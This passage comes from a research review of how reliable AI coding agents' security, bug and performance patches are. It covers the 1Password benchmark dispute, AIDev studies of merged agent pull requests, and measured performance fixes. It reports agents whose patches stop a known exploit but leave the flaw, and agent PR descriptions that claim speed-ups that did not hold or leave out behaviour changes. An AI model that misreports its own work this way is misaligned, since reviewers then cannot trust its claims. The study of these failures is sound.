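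The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, repeats the first and last figures in its advice to developers. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* correctly limits them to complex fixes. Both figures cover every prompt in the study, including those that gave the agent false information. 1Password reports separately that 31% of patches were clean fixes when the agent had only carefully checked, correct guidance, and 15% were when the guidance was wrong.

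flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post that quotes the original paper at length, gives 65.0% for correct guidance. 1Password revised its account on 26 October, and the two figures probably refer to different prompts or different definitions of success.

### The reply from Trail of Bits

On 15 September, the security consultancy Trail of Bits (2026) argued in *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading* that the 26% figure is a poor guide to ordinary work. Two of the nine prompts, which produced 22% of the patches, told the agent to apply the wrong fix. In 36% of the data, which overlaps with that group, the agent could not build or run any code. The models ran at default effort settings, medium for ChatGPT and high for Claude. The rate of clean fixes ranged from 3% to 60% across the six vulnerabilities, so the average depends heavily on which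 ones the researchers picked.

These objections to the headline are fair, but the study's numbers limit how much they can change it. If 15% of the patches from wrong-fix prompts were clean, about 29% of the rest were. If none of the patches from agents that could not run code were clean, about 41% of the others were. Neither company published these estimates, which use the study's grades and don't account for higher effort settings or easier vulnerabilities.

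The grades contain errors too. According to flyingpenguin, they matched the researchers' review in only 65.9% of cases. For the Linux vulnerability, Copy Fail, the graders used the official fix as a reference, but it contained an off-by-one error that the kernel's maintainers corrected in the next change. The same error appeared in 248 of the 783 patches, and the graders flagged it in only 24. For the Chrome vulnerability, around 40% of the patches with the right overall design moved the flaw to another function, and the graders marked many of them as clean.

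Other errors counted against the models. Trail of Bits found that 8% of the ActiveMQ verdicts treated an intended change in behaviour as a fault. Since ActiveMQ supplied about a sixth of the patches, correcting this could raise the overall rate by little more than one percentage point. Counting the remaining 224 Copy Fail patches as failures could lower it by up to 3.7 points. Judging by the known errors, 26% is more likely too high than too low for these tasks, although nobody has regraded the whole set.

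The study had no human baseline either, so it cannot show that people would have done better. The kernel's maintainers had merged the same off-by-one error themselves.

### Why 86% and 26% cannot be subtracted

Trail of Bits also reanalysed the patches from agents that could run code and had not been told to apply the wrong fix. Of these 3,067 patches, 2,634 (86%) blocked the supplied exploit. Trail of Bits states that blocking the exploit does not establish that a repair is complete.

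| | 26.0% | 86% |
|---|---|---|
| Patches covered | All 6,080 | The 3,067 from agents that could run code and had no wrong-fix instruction |
| Standard | Vulnerability resolved, no new one, no erroneous change in behaviour | Supplied exploit no longer works |
| Evidence | Grades from language models | Recorded test results |

The two percentages describe different sets of patches, so the 60% difference between them is not the share of patches that pass the exploit check but are wrong.

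At least about 1,053 (40%) of the 2,634 patches that blocked the exploit were not clean fixes by the study's grades, because only about 1,581 patches (26.0%) were graded clean. Some of the 1,053 may have removed the vulnerability but changed some other behaviour. The published totals don't show how many left the flaw in place, because the study counted about 2,800 patches as resolving the vulnerability, with or without such changes, which is enough to include all 2,634.

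The agents' instructions also partly explain the 86%. Agents that received the exploit were told to stop once their patch defeated it, but the graders also considered other vulnerable paths. Trail of Bits criticises this mismatch, which is fair if the aim is to measure the best work an agent can do. But a developer who tells an agent to keep trying until the exploit fails creates the same mismatch. A blocked exploit is then little proof that the flaw is fixed, for the same reason that passing a test suite was little proof that a GenProg patch was correct.

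Both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute. 1Password sells security software and used the paper to launch a research unit. Trail of Bits sells security reviews and works with OpenAI on a programme in which its engineers use OpenAI's models to find and fix bugs in open-source software. The 1Password paper criticised two patches from that programme. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 pull requests from the programme's first week.

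Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, adds that everyone who wrote the paper had previously worked at Trail of Bits, as had Hussain. Hussain criticises the paper for arithmetic errors and for overlooking earlier research. 1Password has published all 6,480 patches, so outsiders can check both sides' claims.

### Testing more than the exploit

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) reports that a third of one model's crash-stopping patches failed tests written by the projects' maintainers. Pogorelec covered the finding for Help Net Security in October 2026, in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*.

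The researchers collected 112 past bugs from 84 projects written in C, C++, Go and Rust. For each bug, they had the proof of concept, the project's existing tests, and the tests developers added with the official fix. The agents never saw the added tests. For each model, the table shows the share of all 112 bugs for which its patch passed each check, and the share of its crash-stopping patches that failed the added tests.

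| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed existing tests | Passed added tests | Crash-stopping patches that failed added tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 38 of 87 (43.7%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 41 of 95 (43.2%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 33 of 101 (32.7%) |

With only 101 patches, the 95% confidence interval for the last figure runs from about 24% to 42%. The newer model produced more patches that passed everything, but the fall in the last column could be due to chance.

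A reviewer would normally see the results of both the exploit check and the existing tests. Only six of Opus 4.7's patches failed the existing tests, so at least 27 of the 33 that stopped the exploit but failed the added tests passed both checks. Roughly 28% to 33% of the plausible patches therefore failed the added tests.

Not all of these patches left the flaw in place. Le, Shi and Xing illustrate this with PHP's `range()` function, which makes a list of values between two endpoints. A number paired with an empty array made PHP treat both as text and crash. The official fix corrected the check that decides whether the endpoints are text. A more defensive patch raises an error if either endpoint is not text. Both patches stop the crash and pass the existing tests, but the defensive one also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP should accept. Pogorelec's description of patches that stop a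 crash "without fixing the bug" therefore applies to only part of the third. An added test can also be too strict and reject a good patch, as in SWE-bench.

A patch that stops the known exploit but breaks part of a feature still protects against anyone who copies that exploit. It does more harm than good if people stop looking for a proper fix, or if the lost feature matters more than the protection. Le, Shi and Xing call such a patch "strictly worse than no fix at all" because it gives false assurance, but that is too strong as a general rule.

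Another of their experiments suggests why a blocked exploit can be weak evidence that the flaw is fixed. They ran Sonnet 4.0 agents on the 62 Go bugs with and without access to the proof-of-concept exploit. Access mainly helped the agents stop that exploit. The number of patches that stopped it rose from 43 to 59, but the number that passed the added tests rose only from 26 to 30.

Shen, Li and colleagues tested separately whether patches left programs open to other attacks and whether they broke functionality. Their benchmark has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. They chose vulnerabilities whose official fix lay outside the functions in the crash report. They then moved these vulnerabilities into newer versions of the code and altered the surrounding lines so that an agent could not repeat a fix from memory. They ran each patched program on many crashing inputs, then compared its behaviour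 on harmless inputs with that of a program containing a carefully checked fix. Each patch also had to pass the project's tests.

The three best of 11 agents stopped the original exploit in more than 97% of tasks. Their success rates fell to between 75% and 82% when patches had to stop several exploits, and to about half when patches also had to preserve legitimate behaviour. So among patches that stopped the original exploit, damage to legitimate behaviour was at least as common as failure to stop another exploit. The tasks were probably harder than usual, because the researchers had chosen cases in which the crash report pointed away from the cause. Wheeler adds that the best agent solved 59% of the tasks and that 67 tasks were not solved by any agent.

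### What a reviewer needs to see

None of these studies involved people approving or rejecting the patches, so they measure how often a patch blocks the known exploit but leaves the flaw, rather than how often reviewers are misled. In the 2024 experiment on security patches, students often adopted patches that were completely wrong.

| Evidence | Error it could expose |
|---|---|
| An explanation of where the fault begins, and a change that addresses it | mruby's virtual machine gets a new check while its compiler stays wrong |
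| Tests of other inputs and other routes to the same operation | Escaping covers only some characters, or only one routine has a check |
| Valid inputs with their expected results | PHP rejects a mixture of types it should accept |
| Tests that the agent did not see while writing the patch | The patch fits the supplied exploit and little else |

A reviewer should also confirm that the exploit still works on the unpatched program in the same test environment. Otherwise, a broken test setup could look like a successful patch.

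Expected results are the hardest part to obtain. Shen, Li and colleagues could compare each patch with a correct one, which a reviewer usually doesn't have. For PHP's valid inputs, the old program is a reasonable substitute for the correct patch because it handled them properly. It would not help with the mruby inputs that silently gave wrong answers both before and after the patch, because checking those requires someone who knows what Ruby should do.

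Automatic checks can miss errors even when a project uses several of them. Shen, Li and colleagues cite a study of two patching systems in which 16% to 38% of the patches were incorrect, although the systems could pass all the automatic checks. Anthropic told 1Password that developers should run patches to verify them, not just inspect them, and should keep people who know the field as the final reviewers. In the Spring AI case, for example, a reviewer can notice that the unsafe evaluator is still there before anyone finds an input that reaches it.

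Checking whether a patch fixes the underlying flaw takes time. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that the understanding needed to judge a complex security patch is often enough to write a correct one. For such vulnerabilities, an agent may save much less work than the speed of its first patch suggests, and a reviewer who wants to keep all of the time saved has a reason to accept the patch once it blocks the known exploit.

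## Merged agent changes that needed a later fix

When a project merges a wrong patch, someone later has to find and repair the fault. In public projects these repairs are visible in the code's history, and researchers have searched for them in projects that merged agents' work in 2025. Most have used AIDev, a dataset of GitHub pull requests (PRs). According to *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), AIDev contains 932,791 PRs opened by five agents (OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Claude Code) up to 1 August 2025, and 6,618 PRs by people in 818 projects. These PRs include new features, documentation and other changes as well as bug fixes.

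### How often someone repaired a merged change

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged agent PRs and 5,044 merged human PRs from AIDev projects with at least 500 GitHub stars. They counted a PR as repaired if, within 30 days, the project merged a later PR that had AIDev's bug-fix label and changed at least one of the same files, not counting files such as changelogs that nearly every PR touches.

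Two PRs can change the same file for unrelated reasons, so two of the researchers read 50 pairs and judged whether the later PR fixed something that the earlier one had introduced. They agreed on 45 pairs, which they used to develop an AI judge based on Claude Opus 4.8. The judge then labeled the other 4,716 pairs. One of the researchers checked 100 new pairs. The judge had labeled 60 of them as fixes, and 54 of those were fixes, a precision of 90%.

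Of the 4,505 agent PRs with a full 30 days of history, 1,032 (22.9%) had a later bug fix in one of the same files, but only 203 (4.5%) had a confirmed fix. Half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week.

The human PRs end in June 2025, a month before the agent PRs do, so the researchers compared the two groups over the period both cover.

| | Agent PRs | Human PRs |
|---|---|---|
| Merged PRs with 30 days of history | 2,012 | 4,063 |
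| Later bug fix in one of the same files | 20.9% | 14.7% |
| Confirmed fix | 74 (3.68%) | 95 (2.34%) |

Within the 218 projects that had both kinds of PR, the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agent PRs (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The table shows about 13 more repaired changes per 1,000 merges for agent PRs.

This comparison is mainly about Devin and a newly released Codex. It includes only four PRs from Cursor and no confirmed fixes of Copilot's PRs. OpenAI released Codex on 16 May 2025, and each PR needed 30 days of history before 28 June, so Codex's PRs must come almost entirely from its first two weeks.

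The judge's precision was the same for both groups, but each estimate comes from only 30 pairs. If the true precision were 80% for agent PRs and 95% for human ones, which these samples allow, the odds ratio would fall to about 1.4.

A more serious problem is that the researchers searched for fixes only among the PRs in their two groups, and the human group is incomplete. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDev's human PRs as a stratified sample. It has about eight PRs per project over six months, which is very few for a popular project. If a person repaired a change in a PR outside the sample, the researchers missed the repair. People made most of the fixes to human PRs but a minority of the fixes to agent PRs, so the search missed more of the human group's fixes.

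The effect could be large. Suppose the sample held half of the human PRs in these projects and so missed half of the fixes made by people. People made 27.4% of the confirmed fixes to agent PRs and 89.1% of those to human PRs. Adding the missing fixes would raise the number of fixes to agent PRs by 27% and to human PRs by 89%, and the odds ratio would fall from 1.62 to about 1.1. This estimate is rough, partly because the 27.4% comes from the longer period, but the ratio would fall further if the sample held less than half of the human PRs.

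Duma and colleagues removed 1,044 of the 6,618 PRs labeled as human in AIDev (16%) after finding that bots or AI agents had created them. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues acknowledge that unmarked agent PRs may remain in their human group, which would make the human and agent groups look more alike than they are.

Even a real difference would not show that reviewers were more lenient with agents. If agents submitted more faulty changes and reviewers caught the same proportion of them, agents' merged changes would still need later fixes more often.

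The 4.5% rate, or 4.1% after correction for the judge's false positives, is also far below the 15% to 20% of agents' test-passing patches on SWE-bench Verified that failed strengthened tests. Review may have stopped some faulty changes, and a documentation change is harder to get wrong than a bug fix. But Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted a fault only if someone noticed it and fixed it within 30 days, in a labeled PR that changed one of the same files, and they treat their rates as minimums. A patch like GenProg's for Rhino, which brings back an old error in rare searches, could easily go unnoticed for more than a month.

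### Who wrote the repairs

The 203 agent PRs needed 263 fixes in total, as some needed more than one. The same agent opened the fixing PR in 69.6% of cases, a person did in 27.4%, and a different agent did in 3.0%. The missing human PRs bias these shares towards agents. The bias is worst for PRs that projects merged in June, because AIDev has no human PRs from July that could have fixed them. This may help explain why Copilot appears to have made 95% of the fixes to its own PRs.

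*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reports very different results. The researchers traced later changes of any kind, not just fixes, to agents' code through each project's full history. People made 87.7% of the commits that changed this code. Within 30 days of a merge, agents opened 25.5% of the follow-up PRs to Devin's code and 13.3% of those to code from the other four agents. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because they count different kinds of follow-up work. The incomplete human sample is probably another reason.

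The name on a fixing PR also doesn't show who found the fault. A user might report a crash, and a maintainer might then tell the agent to repair its own code. These statistics would count that fix as the agent's, even though a user found the fault.

Some early follow-ups may not be repairs of mistakes. Rahman and colleagues read 20 commits in which Devin changed its own merged code. Fourteen continued the original work, by extending the same feature or fix or by doing the next item in a series of similar PRs. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' judge should have excluded most such cases, but it had to use the PRs' text and code to determine whether a follow-up finished a change or fixed it.

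### What was visible at the time of the merge

Maintainers could give faulty changes more attention if those changes looked different when they arrived. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agent PRs that needed a later fix with those that did not on four measures: time under review, number of commits, amount of rework after the first submission, and number of review items.

PRs that later needed a fix were nearly the same as those that didn't on commits and rework. They had spent slightly less time under review and had slightly fewer review items. These differences were statistically significant but small.

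Within the same project, among PRs that changed the same number of files, those with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of a later fix. Most agent PRs have only a few commits, so a tenfold difference is rare. PRs with twice as many commits had about 1.7 times the odds. Those with ten times as many review items had 2.4 times the odds, the opposite direction from the overall comparison.

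Both results for review items can be true. Projects that review lightly may have more faults to repair, while within one project, reviewers may comment more on difficult changes, which are also more likely to contain faults, so the comments need not have caused the faults. A maintainer could reasonably treat a long series of revisions as a warning, but a wrong patch that looked finished on the first attempt would come without that warning.

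### Changes merged without a recorded review

Many projects merge changes that nobody has visibly reviewed, so a faulty merge does not always mean that a reviewer missed the fault. Duma and colleagues examined the review records of 33,596 agent PRs in projects with more than 100 stars.

| Recorded review | Agent PRs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,621 | 61.4% |
| Only by AI agents | 7,625 | 22.7% |
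| At least one person took part | 5,350 | 15.9% |

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite 61.4% as the share without recorded human review, but that share is 84%. The 61.4% figure is the share without recorded review of any kind.

Both figures are based on all 33,596 PRs, including rejected and unfinished ones, so neither is a share of merged changes. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that projects merged 24,014 of these PRs. Even if none of the 9,582 unmerged PRs had a recorded review, 11,039 merged ones would also have had none. The share of merged agent PRs without a recorded review is therefore between 46% and 86%.

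Someone may have read the code when no review was recorded. Duma and colleagues counted a PR without comments as unreviewed, even if a maintainer had read and silently approved it. Codex opened 65% of the PRs, and its users could review its work before the PR existed. In *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026), only 5.4% of Codex's PRs have review records, compared with 51.2% of Copilot's. Much of the 61.4% may therefore reflect how people used Codex.

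Agent PRs also did not receive less review than human PRs in the same projects. In AIDev projects with both kinds, 28.9% of agent PRs and 34.5% of human PRs had no recorded review. People took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agent PRs and 30.8% of the human ones. But about 26% of their comments on agent PRs were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6% on human PRs.

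Agarwal and colleagues calculated the share of PRs that each project merged without human review. The average across projects was 34.5% for agent PRs and 30.5% for human PRs. Only about a quarter of the agent PRs involved anyone besides the author. An author who has asked an agent for a change may check it carefully, but is also the person most likely to have misunderstood the task in the same way as the agent.

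Unreviewed merges and mistaken approvals both let wrong patches into the code, but only mistaken approvals are evidence of how well reviewers notice errors. Suppose a project receives 100 wrong patches. It merges 50 without review, and reviewers approve 15 of the other 50. The project has accepted 65% of the wrong patches, although its reviewers' false acceptance rate is only 30%. Better evidence about each patch might help the reviewers, but it wouldn't affect the 50 patches merged without review.

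Merging without review can be sensible for a spelling correction or a change that is easy to undo. It becomes overacceptance in the sense used here if the project treats passing tests as stronger evidence than they are. The studies of AIDev don't record why a project skipped review, so they can't distinguish these cases.

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects accepted 83.8% of the agent PRs in its sample and merged most of the accepted ones without revision. It treats this as a sign of trust and adequate code, but acceptance rates alone can't establish either.

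### Reverts and new code problems

A revert undoes an earlier change, so it is stronger evidence of a bad merge than an ordinary edit. Kraishan looked for reverts in the 90 days after each of 26,283 merges, most of them from AIDev's agent PRs. To keep the search manageable, Kraishan checked only the messages of later commits to the file that each PR had changed most.

By this measure, projects reverted 11.5% of human PRs. The rate was clearly lower for Codex (6.1%) and clearly higher for Devin (14.5%). The rates for the other three agents did not differ significantly from the human rate.

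However, the method misses reverts that aren't identified in the commit message, and it counts a commit against the PR even if it reverts someone else's change to the same file. This overcounting may be why the human rate is about five times the rate of confirmed fixes in Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' study, though the longer period also contributes. The agent and human PRs also come from partly different projects. Kraishan's rate for Codex covers 17,756 PRs, but only 9,750 agent PRs of any kind came from the projects that supplied the human ones. So at least 45% of the Codex PRs must come from other projects, which may revert changes less often regardless of who writes them.

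In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) looked for problems in merged code whether or not anyone later fixed them. They ran SonarQube, which checks source code for known kinds of problem, on the code before and after each of 1,210 merged bug-fix PRs by agents in 206 Python projects. Their counts for the five agents add up to 190 PRs (15.7%) that introduced at least one new issue.

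That figure measures something different from the share of wrong patches on SWE-bench Verified, although the two numbers are similar. Of the 1,190 new issues, 1,059 were "code smells" such as repeated text or overly complicated functions, which make code harder to maintain without making it wrong. Another 83 were security-sensitive lines that someone should check. Only 48 were bugs, although SonarQube rated 41 of them at its highest severity.

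The most common bug, with 23 cases, was calling a function with the wrong number of arguments. Python normally raises an error when it reaches such a call, so the mistake goes undetected in testing only if no test runs that line. SonarQube can find this kind of error without running the program, but it can't check whether a patch fixed the intended bug, so it might report no problems in a patch that empties a loop.

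The next table sets these two sets of results beside the confirmed fixes from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' longer period.

| Author | Confirmed fix within 30 days | Apparent revert within 90 days | Bug-fix PRs with a new SonarQube issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5.5% | 6.1% | 13.2% |
| Devin | 3.7% | 14.5% | 26.0% |
| Copilot | 3.5% | 12.5% | 20.8% |
| Cursor | 5.2% | 11.4% | 22.5% |
| Claude Code | 3.2% (2 of 63) | 10.5% | 53.3% (8 of 15) |
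| People | no comparable figure | 11.5% | not measured |

Codex has the highest rate of confirmed fixes and the lowest rates on the other two measures. The studies used different projects and kinds of PR, so these figures can't be used to rank the agents. Cynthia and colleagues also found that most of the differences in SonarQube issues disappeared after they adjusted for the size of the changes.

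### How long agents' code lasts

If projects often merged faulty agent code, they might have to rewrite it sooner than human code. Rahman and colleagues tested this by tracking each of 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged PRs in 215 projects until someone changed it or 2025 ended. They compared agent and human code within the same project and weighted every PR equally to keep a few huge PRs from dominating the result.

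By the end of 2025, developers or agents had changed 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the human lines. At any given time, unchanged agent lines were being changed at a rate about 17% lower than unchanged human lines (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93). The difference was no longer significant when every line had equal weight. Neither analysis supports the concern that projects soon discard agents' code.

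Survival is weak evidence of correctness, though, because people change correct code to add features and leave incorrect code alone if nobody notices the error. Rahman and colleagues therefore also used commit messages to classify the reasons for the changes. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that changed agent code and 32.5% of those that changed human code, a small difference.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, found a larger difference between agent and human code. They followed code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026, so their data include later agents than AIDev does. Agent and human lines disappeared at similar rates, but bug fixes replaced agent lines at a 51% higher rate than human lines. Reverts were also more common for agent code, but not by a statistically significant margin.

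Differences in how commits were classified may explain some of this disagreement. In their second paper, Rahman and colleagues compared keyword rules with language models on 618 commits that people had labeled. The models agreed with those labels about as well as two people agreed with each other, while the keyword rules did much worse. The rules counted one commit that only changed code style as a bug fix because its message began with "fix:".

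Rahman and colleagues then applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data. Agent code needed fewer corrections than human code when changes were labeled by keyword (hazard ratio 0.68), but more when language models did the labeling (1.37). Neither result was statistically significant. After correction for the models' labeling errors, bug fixes made up about a quarter of the changes to agent code and about the same share of the changes to human code.

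Xia and Miller's results and the 1.62 odds ratio suggest that agents' merged code may need somewhat more bug fixing than human code, but the evidence is not firm. All of these studies count only the faults that people found. If reviewers and users overlook more of the errors in agents' code because it looks tidy, agents will seem more reliable than they are.

### A detail that two experts missed in Linux

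The project histories rarely show what a reviewer was thinking. A small change to the Linux kernel is an exception, because both people responsible later explained how they had missed a detail. Corbet (2025), in *Supporting kernel development with large language models*, describes a talk by the kernel developer Sasha Levin about a patch in Linux 6.15 that was written entirely by a language model, including the description. Levin reviewed and tested the patch, then submitted it under his own name.

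The patch replaced a hand-written hash table, a structure for looking up data quickly, with the kernel's standard version:

```c
// old line: hand-written table, with a memory setting at the end
static struct hlist_head event_hash[EVENT_HASHSIZE] __read_mostly;

// new line: the kernel's standard macro, without that setting
static DEFINE_HASHTABLE(event_hash, EVENT_HASH_BITS);
```

The old line ends with `__read_mostly`, which places the table in memory with other data that the kernel often reads but seldom changes. The new line drops it, and the patch's description does not mention this. A reader of Corbet's article noticed the removal and pointed out that another version of the macro, `DEFINE_READ_MOSTLY_HASHTABLE`, would have kept the setting.

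The consequences were slight because the setting is only a performance hint, and another reader argued that removing it might improve a table of this kind. The maintainer who accepted the patch, writing as nevets (2025) in *ReviewGPT*, thought the setting could probably be removed, but in a separate patch. The patch is not wrong by the definition used here, since the program behaves as intended. If nobody restores the setting, a count of later fixes would not include this case.

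Both men had the relevant knowledge. Levin had written the kernel's standard hash table code, and he commented under Corbet's article that he had missed the change too. nevets missed it because he thought Levin had written the patch, and Levin would not have casually removed the setting without saying so. That trust would have been reasonable if Levin had written the code.

In another comment under Corbet's article, he said he would have looked more closely and caught the omission if he had known a model wrote the patch. Although he can't be sure of that in hindsight, it fits the company records analysed by He and colleagues, in which changes with an AI label received slightly more human comments. Levin knew where the patch came from and still overlooked the missing word, so a label alone might not have been enough.

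## Performance fixes merged without a measurement

The `__read_mostly` setting affects only how fast the kernel runs, so ordinary tests would not detect its loss. Similarly, a patch meant to speed up a program can pass every test without making it faster. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, studied how projects handle performance patches from coding agents. They are not the Qi and colleagues who examined GenProg's patches in 2015.

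The researchers began with 71,677 agent PRs in a newer version of AIDev, which runs to October 2025. They used a text filter, then language models, then their own review to narrow these to 1,262 fixes for slow or wasteful code, written by six agents in 582 repositories. Projects had merged 625 of the fixes, closed 480 without merging them and left 157 open. The researchers then ran 53 of the fixes, of which 30 had been merged and 23 rejected.

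### Why ordinary tests cannot show a speed-up

The owner of wavesurfer.js, a library for displaying audio, merged a Codex fix four minutes after opening it. The fix was supposed to save the frequency data for a spectrogram so that zooming would not compute it again. This sketch uses invented names:

```js
if (this.savedAudio === audio) {
    return this.savedFrequencies; // reuse the earlier result
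}
// otherwise compute the frequencies again
// (no line ever sets this.savedAudio)
```

The code never stores the audio it compares against, so the program still recomputes the frequencies each time it draws from decoded audio. A test of the picture passes because the picture is correct.

A test can also time the code, but a single timing is weak evidence. Earlier research reviewed by Qi and colleagues found that factors such as the order in which a program's parts are linked can make a slower version look faster. Java programs speed up as they run, and many Java benchmarks never reach a steady speed. On cloud servers, researchers could detect a 10% slowdown only by running both versions on the same machine in random order.

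A sound measurement therefore runs the old and new versions on the same machine and the same input, alternates between them many times, and reports the spread of the results. The input should resemble real use, since a method that helps with thousands of items can be slower with four. The measurement should also cover likely drawbacks, such as the extra memory a cache uses to save time. Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, found 96 PRs that reported a gain in speed or data access from caching or buffering, but only 17 of them also reported higher memory use.

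### A fix merged after 1.1 hours

Cal.com makes scheduling software, and its `getSlots` function finds the times when someone can book a meeting. In PR 21371, Devin reported that the function took about 6 seconds to process hundreds of date ranges because it kept scanning all the slots it had already found. Devin's version sorts the slot boundaries and stops at the first match. According to the PR description, this cut the time to about 70 milliseconds.

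Devin also added a test that builds up to 2,000 date ranges and fails if `getSlots` takes two seconds or more. Three minutes after the PR opened, a maintainer suggested a limit of one second. A second maintainer later approved the PR, and the first merged it 1.1 hours after it opened, but nobody reported repeating the measurement.

The claim may well be true. Replacing repeated scans with a search that stops early is a standard way to get a large speed-up, and the maintainers may have timed the code without saying so. The new test provides some evidence, since it passes only if the new code handles the test data in under two seconds. But it does not time the old code. Although it would catch a later return to 6 seconds, the function could slow from 70 milliseconds to 1.9 seconds, a factor of 27, and still pass.

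Another agent's test, for the build tool rsbuild, allowed 100 milliseconds for a task that the old code finished in about 0.04 milliseconds, so the test passed with or without the fix.

In *Finding and fixing O(n²) performance bottlenecks*, Cal.com's Keith Williams (2025) recommends a stronger check, in which projects run benchmarks on realistic data for every PR, compare the times and block merges that make the code slower. Such a benchmark would have supplied the missing comparison for PR 21371.

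### What happened when researchers ran merged fixes

Qi and colleagues chose their 30 merged fixes from 216 that had changed a test, picking ones they could build and run without a network, database or user interface. For each fix, they ran the old and new versions alternately at three input sizes, 12 times per version at each size, and judged the fix by the results at the largest size.

A fix counted as successful if it made the code at least 5% faster by a statistically significant margin. If its description claimed a specific gain, the confidence interval also had to reach that number.

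| Result | All fixes | Fixes that claimed a number | Other fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 18 | 4 | 14 |
| Faster, but less than claimed | 3 | 3 | not applicable |
| No significant gain, or slower | 9 | 3 | 6 |

Most of the successful fixes therefore came with no specific claim about the size of the gain. Three of the nine failures were slower than the old code, and the other six did not reach a 5% gain. Small, self-contained fixes are overrepresented in the sample and their gains disappear easily, so the failure rate among all merged fixes may be lower.

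The result often depended on the input size. One fix for the library java-util replaced a linear search of the keys in a small map with a binary search. The new search was 9% slower with the four keys in the PR's test, but 4.8 times as fast with 600.

The tests supplied with the fixes rarely checked for a speed-up. In 17 of the 28 cases where these tests could run on the old code, they passed there too. Only two of the 30 fixes came with tests that failed on the old code for a performance reason.

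The researchers also generated tests for the changed lines and compared the outputs of the two versions. The outputs differed for 24 of the same 30 fixes. For ten of these, the difference was intended or had no consequences. The other 14 fixes changed the program's behaviour in ways their descriptions did not mention, on inputs their own tests did not cover.

Ten of those 14 can reasonably be called defects, because the new code failed or gave a different result on inputs the function was meant to handle. The faster search in java-util, for example, could miss a key if the program added the keys in descending order, an error the project later repaired. A fix to an access-control library could make a role lose a permission granted by its parent role. A fix to a statistics library used a quicker formula whose error could reach 13% for numbers far from zero. The remaining four are harder to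 classify, because their importance depends on what other code expects.

The 14 behaviour changes overlap with the speed results, so the two counts should not be added together. The published totals don't show how many of these 14 fixes also delivered their full speed-up, but at least two must have, because only 12 of the 30 fixes fell short. Between 4 and 16 fixes therefore delivered their full speed-up without an unannounced change in behaviour.

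### The rejected fixes

The researchers also sampled 30 rejected fixes whose descriptions reported a measurement, and could run 23 of them. They reproduced the claimed improvement fully for six, partly for four, and not at all for 13.

One failed fix, to the database engine opteryx, made a query on 1,000 rows run 80 times slower. Another did not contain the change it described, so the built program was identical to the old one. Cal.com had also rejected a fix that turned out to make its time-zone code 25% slower and return only half of the available slots for one time zone.

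Projects had also turned down real improvements, including one that cut chart redraws by a factor of 37. A project may have good reason to reject a working fix, such as disliking its design. Two of the ten fixes whose claims held fully or partly also broke existing behaviour.

Qi and colleagues chose and tested the two groups differently, so comparing 18 out of 30 with 6 out of 23 does not show that maintainers can recognise the fixes that work.

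| | Merged fixes | Rejected fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Selected because | They changed a test and were practical to run | They reported a measurement |
| Runs | 12 per version at each of three sizes | 3 per version |
| Workload | Included the size used in the PR's own test | Built by an AI agent for 16 of the 23 |
| Success with a numeric claim | The confidence interval reaches the claim | At least half of the claimed gain |
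| Success without a number | At least 5% faster | At least 20% faster |

Suppose a fix is described as making a program twice as fast, but a precise measurement shows that the program is 1.6 times as fast. The fix would count as a success in the rejected group but fall short in the merged group. A fix that makes the program 10% faster, and is described without a number, would fall short in the rejected group but count as a success in the merged one.

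Comparing only fixes with numeric claims removes some of these differences, but those in sampling and workload remain. The measured result reached the claimed number for 4 of 10 merged fixes and 2 of 16 rejected ones. With so few cases, this gap could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.16).

### What acceptance followed

Projects merged 57% of the fixes they closed. The rate was higher where the repository had already merged more PRs from the same agent.

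| Earlier PRs from the same agent | Performance fixes merged |
|---|---|
| None submitted | 37% |
| Some submitted, none merged | 31% |
| 1 to 4 merged | 51% |
| 5 to 19 merged | 58% |
| 20 or more merged | 70% |

Acceptance varied more with how often the repository had merged earlier PRs from any agent. Repositories that had merged at most 40% of them accepted 33% of the performance fixes, while those that had merged more than about 90% accepted 84%. This association remained after adjusting for the agent, the size and content of the fix, and other factors.

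The kind of test included with a fix made no detectable difference to whether it was accepted. Projects accepted 51% of fixes with a performance test or benchmark, 54% of those with only functional tests and 58% of those that changed no tests. Reviewers asked for a measurement in only 3% of the rejected PRs, and 61% of rejections had no stated reason.

Maintainers may still have responded to the code itself. Deletions made up 26% of the changed lines in a typical merged fix and 15% in a typical rejected one, a difference that also appeared within repositories. Claude Opus also compared 40 pairs of fixes without seeing the outcomes, each pair with one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same repository. It preferred the merged fix in 33 pairs, often because the rejected one added more machinery. The model may have remembered some outcomes from training, and some merged fixes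 may have improved during review. Even so, the result suggests that many decisions reflected visible differences between the patches, though those differences were not evidence of a speed-up.

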